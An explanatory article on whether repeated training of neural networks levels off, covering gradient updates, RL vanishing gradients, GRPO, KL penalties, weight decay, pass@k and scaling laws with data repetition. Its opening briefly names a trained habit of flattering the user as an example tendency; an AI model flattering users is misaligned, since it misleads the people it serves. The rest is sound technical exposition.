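# Whether repeated training has a ceiling: limits on the growth of abilities and dispositions in neural networks

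## What it means for a trained ability to grow

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To set those numbers, a training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures how far the output falls short, changes each number a little, and repeats this many thousands of times. The language models behind today's chatbots acquire abilities this way, such as writing software or solving competition mathematics, as well as tendencies, such as politeness, a readiness to refuse certain requests, or a habit of flattering the user. Engineers, who pay for the computing time, care whether an ability or tendency would keep getting stronger if the training continued. People who work on AI safety care too, because a dangerous skill that levels off is a different problem from one that keeps growing.

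The question has no single answer, partly because "stronger" can refer to several quantities that behave quite differently.

### Parameters, losses and updates

The network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters. Most are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. A fairly small language model has about eight billion parameters.

The algorithm uses a measure of error, called the loss, to move the network's weights in a useful direction. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the text. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

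The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and all the others stayed put. A training update moves every parameter a small step against its slope. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, write the rule as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)),

where w(t) stands for all the parameters after t updates, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small number that the trainer picks. If one parameter stands at 0.80, its slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the update takes it to 0.78. Large training runs use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same, and whatever a network can do after training is the accumulated result of such steps.

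### What each stage of training rewards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers train a language model. Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, so pretraining rewards resemblance to that text, whether the text is right or wrong. If people often make a certain mistake in a certain context, a model that predicts the mistake gets a lower loss.

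Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. The model now gets a lower loss for imitating those answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. Each attempt is scored, and the update makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, called a verifiable reward, such as whether a final answer is correct or software passes a test. The experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 mathematics problems per update, with 16 attempts at each. The algorithm subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each attempt's score. If four attempts are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0, the average is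 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The update then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but it can reward only what appears among the attempts.

The base model for a stage of further training is the model that stage starts from. The term usually means the model that pretraining produces.

### Size, probability and length

Parameters have no built-in limit on their size. Soudry and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier, a one-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes, trained on data that a straight boundary can separate without error. As the updates continue, the overall size of the parameters grows without bound, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and the loss approaches zero. The parameters' proportions to one another, called their direction, converge to fixed values. The direction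 alone determines which class the classifier assigns to an input, so doubling every parameter changes none of its decisions.

Something similar happens in real language models. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) tracked 104 saved copies of T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, through its pretraining. The overall magnitude of the parameters grew as the square root of the number of training steps, while their direction changed less and less from one copy to the next. This pattern has been observed in a few models but not proved in general. A trainer can limit the growth by adding a penalty for large parameters, but nothing in the basic update rule stops it for as long as training runs.

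The probability of a behaviour, by contrast, cannot exceed 1. Suppose a network turns an internal score s into the probability of answering "yes" through the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 5 gives 99.3%, and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. The score can keep doubling, but the probability can barely rise any further. Much of what people call the strengthening of a tendency is a rise in this kind of probability, so it has a mathematical limit.

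Some scales, unlike a percentage score on a fixed test, have no maximum. One is the length of task that a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can finish doubles about every seven months. Later measurements give a faster rate.

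The same improvement can look small on a bounded scale, such as accuracy, and large on an unbounded one, such as the length of task a system can finish. If a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a chain of about 69 steps. Raising that rate to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the chain about ten times longer, at 693 steps. Real tasks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, since a system may notice and repair its own errors.

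### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a system can do at a task under stated conditions, such as the prompt, the tools available, the number of attempts and the length allowed for an answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers commonly infer a capability from success at tasks thought to require it, and that this conflates the capability being absent, partly present and robustly present.

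Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the idea of a capability with Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room, he will get some vases wrong, although he knows as much as before. His score there is his expressed capability, which is how well he does under the conditions in which someone actually tests or employs him. His latent capability is what he would score with a good lamp and time to handle the glaze. For a language model, a better prompt, more attempts, tools, or a little further training play the role of the lamp, and supplying them is called elicitation.

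A disposition is how likely a system is to act in a certain way when it could act otherwise. Kevin can recognize forged porcelain, but whether he warns the buyer when a friend is selling a forgery depends on his disposition. Values here are broad dispositions, such as honesty, that show across many different situations.

A model that lacks an ability can look the same from outside as one that has the ability but is disposed not to use it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) describes three language models that, under ordinary prompts for stories and problem-solving, did not include content that breaks cause and effect, such as supernatural events. When the researchers asked for such content outright, the models supplied it in 80 to 87% of cases. A tester who had seen only the ordinary prompts might have concluded that the models could not write it, though they clearly could. The percentages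 are rough, because the researchers intended their counts as description and did not design them for statistical comparison.

Success can also be misleading. Kevin might have seen all these vases before and memorised the labels, or he might be sorting them by wear, which happens to give the same result. Harding and Sharadin therefore ask for reliable success that is not a coincidence, and they propose a test. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24 but stay the same when the question is reworded. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would fail the first check.

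### Why "can the model do it?" needs a number of attempts

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a sampling routine draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Pass@k, the standard measure that accounts for this, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

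For a single problem the calculation is short. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of single attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^1024, or about 95%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct answer |
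|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 231 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 95% |

The model is the same in the top and bottom rows. A tester who allows one attempt will report that the model cannot solve the problem, while one who allows a thousand will report that it can, and both measurements will be correct. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Repeating the same wrong answer a thousand times does not improve the chance of solving the problem.

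In practice, nobody knows p in advance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) drew 200 attempts per problem from Codex, an early code-writing model, and counted the correct ones. From n attempts with c correct, they estimated pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems, which vary widely in difficulty. Three problems printed in the paper had single-attempt success chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred attempts, success is almost certain on the two easier ones and has a chance of about 39% on the hardest. Over all 164 problems in the test, Codex solved 28.8% with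 one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) allowed models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. On a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain may be luck, because they checked only the final answer. On a set of programming contest problems, no Pythia model solved any problem even with 10,000 attempts, so their chances of success are very low, though not necessarily zero.

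Saying that a model "can" solve a problem means little without a limit on attempts. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every sequence of tokens a non-zero probability would solve every problem, given unlimited attempts. Harding and Sharadin imagine such a model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random from its vocabulary. It could produce any proof, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a particular ten-token answer would take about 10^47 attempts on average.

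Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the correct attempt. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, produced at least one working program within a hundred attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues chose one attempt per problem without running the tests, using the model's highest average log-probability per token, the chosen program worked for 44.5% of the problems.

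### Three questions about a ceiling

People who ask whether training has a ceiling may be asking any of these:

1. Does one recipe, applied to one model, level off? A recipe here is the full set of training choices: algorithm, data, objective and settings.
2. Can further training take a model beyond what its base model could already do?
3. Do successive models, with new data, new sizes and new recipes, level off?

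The number of attempts matters most when judging whether further training goes beyond the base model. Suppose that training raises the model's chance of solving the problem in the table from 0.3% to 60%. Measured by one attempt, the model has gained an ability. But its chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts has risen only from 95% to practically 100%, so one could fairly say that it already had the ability and training made it dependable. Researchers disagree about how much of what RL achieves is this kind of gain in dependability.

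Performance can level off within one training recipe while still improving across successive recipes and models, and the two are easy to confuse. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters by RL on mathematics problems and fitted a curve to its progress. The curve flattens towards an asymptote, the level that performance approaches as computation grows while model, data and recipe stay fixed. For one version of the recipe, the asymptote was a success rate of 0.52. Changing the numerical precision of the calculations in the network's last layer raised it to 0.61. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a still higher asymptote, and an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that it overtook the smaller model with one-sixth of the smaller model's RL computation.

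The two improvements in this example do not show that improvement can continue indefinitely. Only results from successive models can show whether the next change of model or recipe will help as much. The plateau itself is not always observed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it usually appears only late in training, far beyond the point at which most runs exhaust their computing budget, so an asymptote is often extrapolated from a curve that was still rising when the run stopped.

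## Why updates shrink as a behaviour is learned

The size of a training update depends on the gradient, which depends on how likely the network already is to produce the behaviour. Under the usual training objectives, the gradient shrinks as that probability approaches 1, so further repetitions add less. A learning curve can therefore flatten even when the data are perfect and the network has spare capacity.

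### Imitating a given answer

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j),

where z_k is the logit of token k. The loss is −ln p for the token that actually came next. Differentiating it gives a simple result:

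slope of the loss on logit k = p_k − y_k,

where y_k is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. An update moves against the slope. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, the update pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 0.8. At a probability of 0.99 the push is only 0.01.

When a model chooses between two answers using a single score s, its probability of giving the trained answer is p = 1/(1 + e^−s). Each update adds η(1 − p) to the score, where η is the learning rate, so updates shrink as p rises. At a learning rate of 0.1, a model that starts at 50% needs about 100 updates to reach 90%, about 1,000 to reach 99% and about 10,000 to reach 99.9%. Each further tenfold reduction in the chance of a wrong answer takes roughly ten times as many updates as the one before.

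That calculation assumes the examples always agree. Suppose instead a phrase continues with "tea" in 70% of the training text and with "coffee" in the rest. The average slope on "tea" across the examples is p − 0.7, which is zero when p reaches 0.7. Individual updates still push the logit up and down, but they cancel out, so no amount of repetition takes the probability of "tea" to 100%.

### Reinforcing the model's own attempts

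In imitation, a confident mistake produces the largest update. RL behaves differently, because it can only strengthen answers that the model produces. In the same two-way choice, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward is p, and its slope with respect to the score s is p(1 − p).

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that for any number of options, the slope on an option's logit is the option's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Here the right answer has probability p and its reward exceeds the average by 1 − p, so the slope is again p(1 − p).

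| Probability of the right answer | Push from imitation, 1 − p | Average push from RL, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The two methods are almost equally slow when an answer's probability is close to 100%, but RL is much slower when the probability is close to zero. With the learning rate of 0.1 used above, imitation raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 50% in about 80 updates, while RL needs about 10,000.

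Mei and colleagues proved that this kind of RL eventually reaches the best option, with the shortfall in reward shrinking in proportion to 1/t after t updates. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than this, apart from a constant factor. Halving the remaining shortfall therefore requires doubling the total number of updates.

The constant can make learning very slow. In one of their examples, three options give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy (the model seen as a probability distribution over its possible answers) is close to always choosing the best option after 100 updates. If the best option starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, this takes more than 7,000 updates. The second-best option comes up more often at first, so its probability grows faster. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9. The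 best option's updates are then small, because its advantage is only about 0.1 and is multiplied by its tiny probability. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, adds that in problems with many linked decisions the same method can need exponentially many updates to get even moderately close to the best policy.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version for models that write whole sequences. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward, a measure of its spread, over the model's possible answers to one prompt. The gradient of the average reward for that prompt is then at most

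6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. If nearly all of a model's answers earn the same reward, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient, however bad that reward is. The same holds at the start of each round of PPO, a widely used RL algorithm.

Their experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets. Three of these contained many prompts for which the model's outputs earned nearly the same low reward. In one of the three, the task was to answer questions about a passage, but before fine-tuning the model often continued the passage instead. RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10 on this dataset, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. When the supervised stage used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, the model still reached 96% of the reward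 it got after the full stage.

Razin and colleagues tested whether RL failed here only because the model never happened to sample a good answer. They built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. RL still made very little progress on inputs with little spread in reward, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly.

### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

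Practical RL uses a handful of attempts at each problem instead of exact averages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common way of doing this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average reward for the group of attempts at the same problem, as in the earlier example with four right answers out of sixteen. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that attempt.

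If all the attempts succeed, each one equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if they all fail. Such a group is silent: its rewards contribute nothing to the update. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 is silent is

p^16 + (1 − p)^16.

The share of groups that produce no update is 98% at a success rate of 0.1% and 85% at 1%. It falls to about three in 100,000 at a success rate of 50%, then rises back to 85% at 99%.

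The average push on a rare skill therefore comes from occasional large pushes separated by long stretches with none. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the occasional pushes larger. With one success among sixteen attempts, the success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. At a success rate of 0.1%, the division raises the average push about fourfold, to roughly 0.004, which is still less than a hundredth of the push at 50%.

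Larger groups also help, but they require more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. At a 1% success rate, 53% of groups that size contain no success and so give no learning signal, compared with 85% of groups of 16. At a 0.1% success rate, a group would need 693 attempts to have an even chance of containing at least one success.

As training goes on, easy problems stop contributing to updates. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of problems with a perfect score kept rising during a run, so fewer problems in each batch contributed anything. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, draws extra problems and discards those whose answers all get the same score, until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. With this method, the model reached the same performance in less time. Khatri and colleagues dropped the groups of answers with identical scores without replacing them,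 and permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the level at which their fitted curve flattened.

Filtering saves computation but does not restore a training signal for the problems it removes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size makes it almost certain that the hardest problems will be discarded, which narrows training to problems of middling difficulty. It varies the number of attempts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which also uses groups of 16, keeps dynamic sampling and increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems. This strengthens the update from a correct answer but has no effect on groups without one.

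### A penalty for moving away from the old policy

So far nothing has stopped the score from rising, however slowly. Many RL recipes add something that does, a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood when the stage began. The penalty uses the KL divergence. To compute it, take answers drawn from the new policy and average the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The trainer then maximises

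average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets how much drifting costs.

For the two-way choice, let p₀ be the old probability of the rewarded answer. Setting the slope of this objective to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + 1/β.

The best policy under the penalty has a score exactly 1/β higher than the old one, which means that the odds of the rewarded answer have been multiplied by e^(1/β). With any number of possible answers y, the same calculation gives

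new policy(y) ∝ old policy(y) × exp(reward(y)/β).

Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and its probability settles at about 7%. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000 and its probability settles at about 99.6%. Training for longer doesn't change either final probability. A behaviour that starts with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the reward.

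Even when the resting point is high, a rare behaviour still starts slowly, because the slope of the penalised objective is p(1 − p) × (1 − β × the rise in the score so far), which is close to zero when p is. Mei and colleagues studied a related method, a bonus for keeping the choice varied, which leads to the same optimum as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. With the bonus, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially instead of in proportion to 1/t, but the policy that training approaches doesn't choose any option with certainty.

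In practice, the penalty often restrains training much less than its name suggests. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. The formula predicts that at this value even a behaviour with a starting probability of one in a billion would reach about 99%, although it applies only loosely because GRPO rescales rewards. The iterative version of GRPO also resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, which lets the score rise by another 1/β. With β = 0.5, the behaviour that stopped at 7% would reach 36% after a second full round, 80% after a third and 97% after a fourth. Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out, in line with several reports on large training runs.

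PPO and GRPO also clip each update, which limits how much changing an answer's probability can improve the training objective on a single batch of attempts. The new probability is always compared with that of a recent copy of the model, so clipping slows the change but does not limit its total over training.

### Growth without a bound

If there is no penalty and the examples never contradict one another, the score keeps rising without limit, but more and more slowly. In the imitation example, the number of updates needed to reach a score s grows almost in proportion to e^s, so the score grows like the logarithm of the number of updates. Going from 1,000 updates to 10,000 adds about 2.3 to the score, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000.

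This is the simplest case of the theorem by Soudry and colleagues on linear classifiers, whose parameters grow logarithmically while their direction settles. They also proved that the final direction is the one whose boundary between the two classes leaves the widest possible gap on both sides, called the maximum margin. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, so after long training almost the whole gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and the updates keep turning the boundary away from them. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the final direction typically falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues proved the same pattern for softmax classifiers with more than two classes.

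In another experiment, a multi-layer network was trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the magnitude of the last layer's weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate reached zero on the training images and fell from 12.4% to 8.9% on held-out images. But the loss on the held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because larger weights made the network more confident about the images it still got wrong. Stopping the training early because of that rising loss would have produced a less accurate network.

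Weight decay stops this growth. At every update it shrinks each weight by a small fraction of its current size, which is equivalent to adding λ times the weight to its slope. As the score rises, the push from the data fades and the pull towards zero gets stronger, and the weight stops growing when the two are equal. In the one-score example, this happens when 1 − p = λs. With λ = 0.001, the score settles at about 5.2, a probability of 99.5%. Decay ten times weaker raises the score only to about 7.2, or 99.9%. Weight decay can also change the decision rule, because the boundary that minimises a loss with a fixed penalty is generally not the one with the maximum margin, as Soudry and colleagues note.

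### How firmly a large margin holds

A score of 5 already means a probability of 99.3%, but raising it to 10 might still make the behaviour harder to dislodge. How much harder depends on what is dislodging it, and the one-score example gives only a rough idea.

Scaling up every weight in a linear model does not protect a behaviour against changes in the input. Suppose a behaviour has a score of 5 and a misleading phrase in the prompt lowers the score by 6, which overturns the behaviour. A score of 10 would survive a drop of 6, but if the score reached 10 because every weight doubled, the phrase now lowers it by 12 and still overturns the behaviour. Protection comes from a better direction of the weights, one that gives a higher score relative to their size.

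Training on the opposite answer can undo a learned preference much faster than imitation builds it. At a learning rate of 0.1, imitation takes about 220,000 updates to raise the score from a 50% start to 10. Examples of the opposite answer bring it back to 50% in about 110 updates, because each update is nearly full size while the model is confidently wrong. For a score of 5, the figures are about 1,500 and 60.

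Undoing it with RL is much harder. With a score of 10, the alternative comes up about once in 22,000 attempts, so nearly every group provides no learning signal, and the reversal takes about as long as the original 220,000 updates. Razin and colleagues identify two common situations in which RL gradients vanish: when training must reverse an existing behaviour, and when the task's text looks unlike the pretraining data. A tendency could therefore look deeply fixed to a trainer who relies on rewards, yet be reversed with a few worked examples. Experiments are needed to determine how far this applies to trained values in large models.

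### Many behaviours in one network

The arithmetic for a single behaviour is less reliable in a large network, where thousands of behaviours share the same parameters. The theorems assume much simpler settings. Mei and colleagues gave every option its own adjustable number and used exact gradients. Soudry and colleagues could extend their result to a multi-layer network only when a single layer is trained and the on-off pattern of its units has stopped changing. In T5-base, the parameters grew as the square root of the number of training steps, much faster than logarithmically.

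Sharing parameters also changes which remedies work. In a linear model, the trainer can offset the shrinking gradient by taking bigger steps, and Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this speeds up convergence considerably. In a language model, a higher learning rate magnifies the updates from every prompt equally, so the weak signals from some prompts stay just as weak relative to the others. When Razin and colleagues raised the learning rate by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 on the question-answering task, the reward fell each time. Adam, the standard refinement of the update rule, has the same limitation because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch.

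The formula p(1 − p) predicts that a model will improve, however slowly, on a problem that regularly produces mixed groups. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found many exceptions in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They trained three small models on mathematics and tracked the problems that each model at first solved less than 10% of the time. When training levelled off, each model's success rate was still below 10% on between 17% and 30% of these problems, even though it had produced some correct attempts and the updates had rewarded them.

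Chen, He and Zhao then tried the obvious remedies. They kept the mix at one correct attempt to seven wrong ones, replaying stored successes when there were too few new ones. They also enlarged the groups to 64 attempts, removed the KL penalty, loosened the clipping, and fine-tuned the model directly on correct solutions. None of this closed the gap between the stubborn problems and the other hard ones.

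The stubborn problems differed from the others in the direction of their gradients, which had little in common with the rest. A typical problem benefits from updates made on hundreds of similar problems, but the stubborn ones got almost no such help. Many of the model's correct answers to them followed from incoherent or mistaken reasoning, so some of the successes that training rewarded may have been luck. Rewording or adding problems during RL did not align their gradients with the others. An extensive extra stage of training before RL aligned them considerably, which suggests that the obstacle was what the model had learned before RL.

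## How training data limits what can be learned

Before RL, a model learns mostly from its pretraining text, and that text can limit learning however long the training lasts. In the earlier example, "tea" follows a phrase 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that has learned these proportions exactly still has an average loss of 0.61 on that word, and more text of the same kind cannot lower it. Ordinary writing contains many such choices, so a language model's average loss has a minimum above zero. Researchers use fitted formulas called scaling laws to estimate this minimum and how fast models approach it.

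### The floor under the loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computation spent, so each doubling of one of these quantities cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers could use such laws to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

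Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computation. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which trainers usually lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Across a large range of tests, it outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computation.

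They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, called the irreducible loss. It is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. The second term is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters with which to approximate that predictor. The third is the extra loss from seeing only D tokens, once each. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

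For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens at every step. If the model grew without limit on the same text, the second term would vanish and the loss would fall to about 1.85. The remaining 0.16 above the floor is due to the data, and halving this gap would take about 12 times as much text.

Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. They found that the original fit had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the program had stopped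 early.

| Chinchilla's predicted loss | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Added by limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Added by limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total with unlimited size | 1.85 | 1.89 |

The totals barely differ, but the re-fit puts Chinchilla much closer to the floor, and halving its data term would take about seven times as much text instead of 12. The re-fit also resolves a contradiction between the original constants, which imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla's actual training, which used 20. The new constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the practical advice holds up.

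The floor is less certain than the advice. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate. The chart's colour scale covers only losses from 2 to 5, so both floors are extrapolations. A floor also depends on the mixture of text and the method of splitting it into tokens. Computer code would have a lower floor because it is more predictable than prose.

### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on skill

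Much of the irreducible loss comes from choices that involve no skill, such as which synonym an author prefers or what a character is called. An ideal predictor could not predict these with certainty, but it would correctly predict the answer to any problem where the context determines it. A model that reached the irreducible loss would therefore be extremely capable at any skill that predicting the text requires.

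The average loss also hides improvement on the tokens that matter most. Suppose that one token in 10,000 decides whether a piece of reasoning is right, and that training raises the model's probability for that token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00045. A model could therefore go from nearly always failing at such reasoning to nearly always succeeding with almost no visible change in its average loss.

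Chinchilla and Gopher are a rough real example of how a small fall in loss can accompany a clear gain in skill. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is about 0.06, or 3%, lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. This is a single pair of models, and they differed in some details of training besides size and data. Still, it suggests that knowing a model is within 0.2 of the floor is little help in identifying which skills it still lacks.

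### What repeating the text can buy

If more data lowers the third term, the supply of text matters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the stock of web text grows by 3%, while the computation that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. The obvious response is to train on the same text several times. Each complete pass is called an epoch.

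Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, to measure what the extra epochs are worth. A model that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. For larger numbers of passes, they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

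effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes. The constant R* came out at about 15, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5. No number of epochs is worth more than 16. Entered in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 16 times the text would cut Chinchilla's data term from 0.163 to about 0.075, so on this account even endless repetition closes only about half of the gap.

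The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. In practice, the network starts to overfit, meaning that it memorises accidental details of its training text and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some of their own runs, including at 44 epochs, but left it out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. Regularisation means any measure that discourages overfitting, and weight decay is the usual one in language models.

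Newer laws include the harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. In their account, a repeated token still counts as data, but repetition adds a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U,

with P a fitted constant. It grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to the text, since a larger network can memorise more of a given text. They then trained the models that three different laws recommended for 500 million unique tokens and the same budget of computation. Their own law called for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 17.7. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Muennighoff and colleagues' law led to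 a smaller model with seven epochs and a perplexity of 19.3, and Hoffmann and colleagues' to ten epochs and 20.4.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, arrived at nearly the same quantity by comparing each repeated run directly with a run on fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

0.02 × (R × N/U)^1.07.

When a billion unique tokens are repeated for four epochs, the repetition raises the loss by about 0.006 bits per byte for a model with 100 million parameters and about 0.018 for one with 300 million. With the text held at a billion tokens, the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to four on web text. A rule such as "four epochs are safe" therefore holds only for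 a certain ratio of text to parameters.

Replaying each portion of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. Repeating code did more harm than repeating books.

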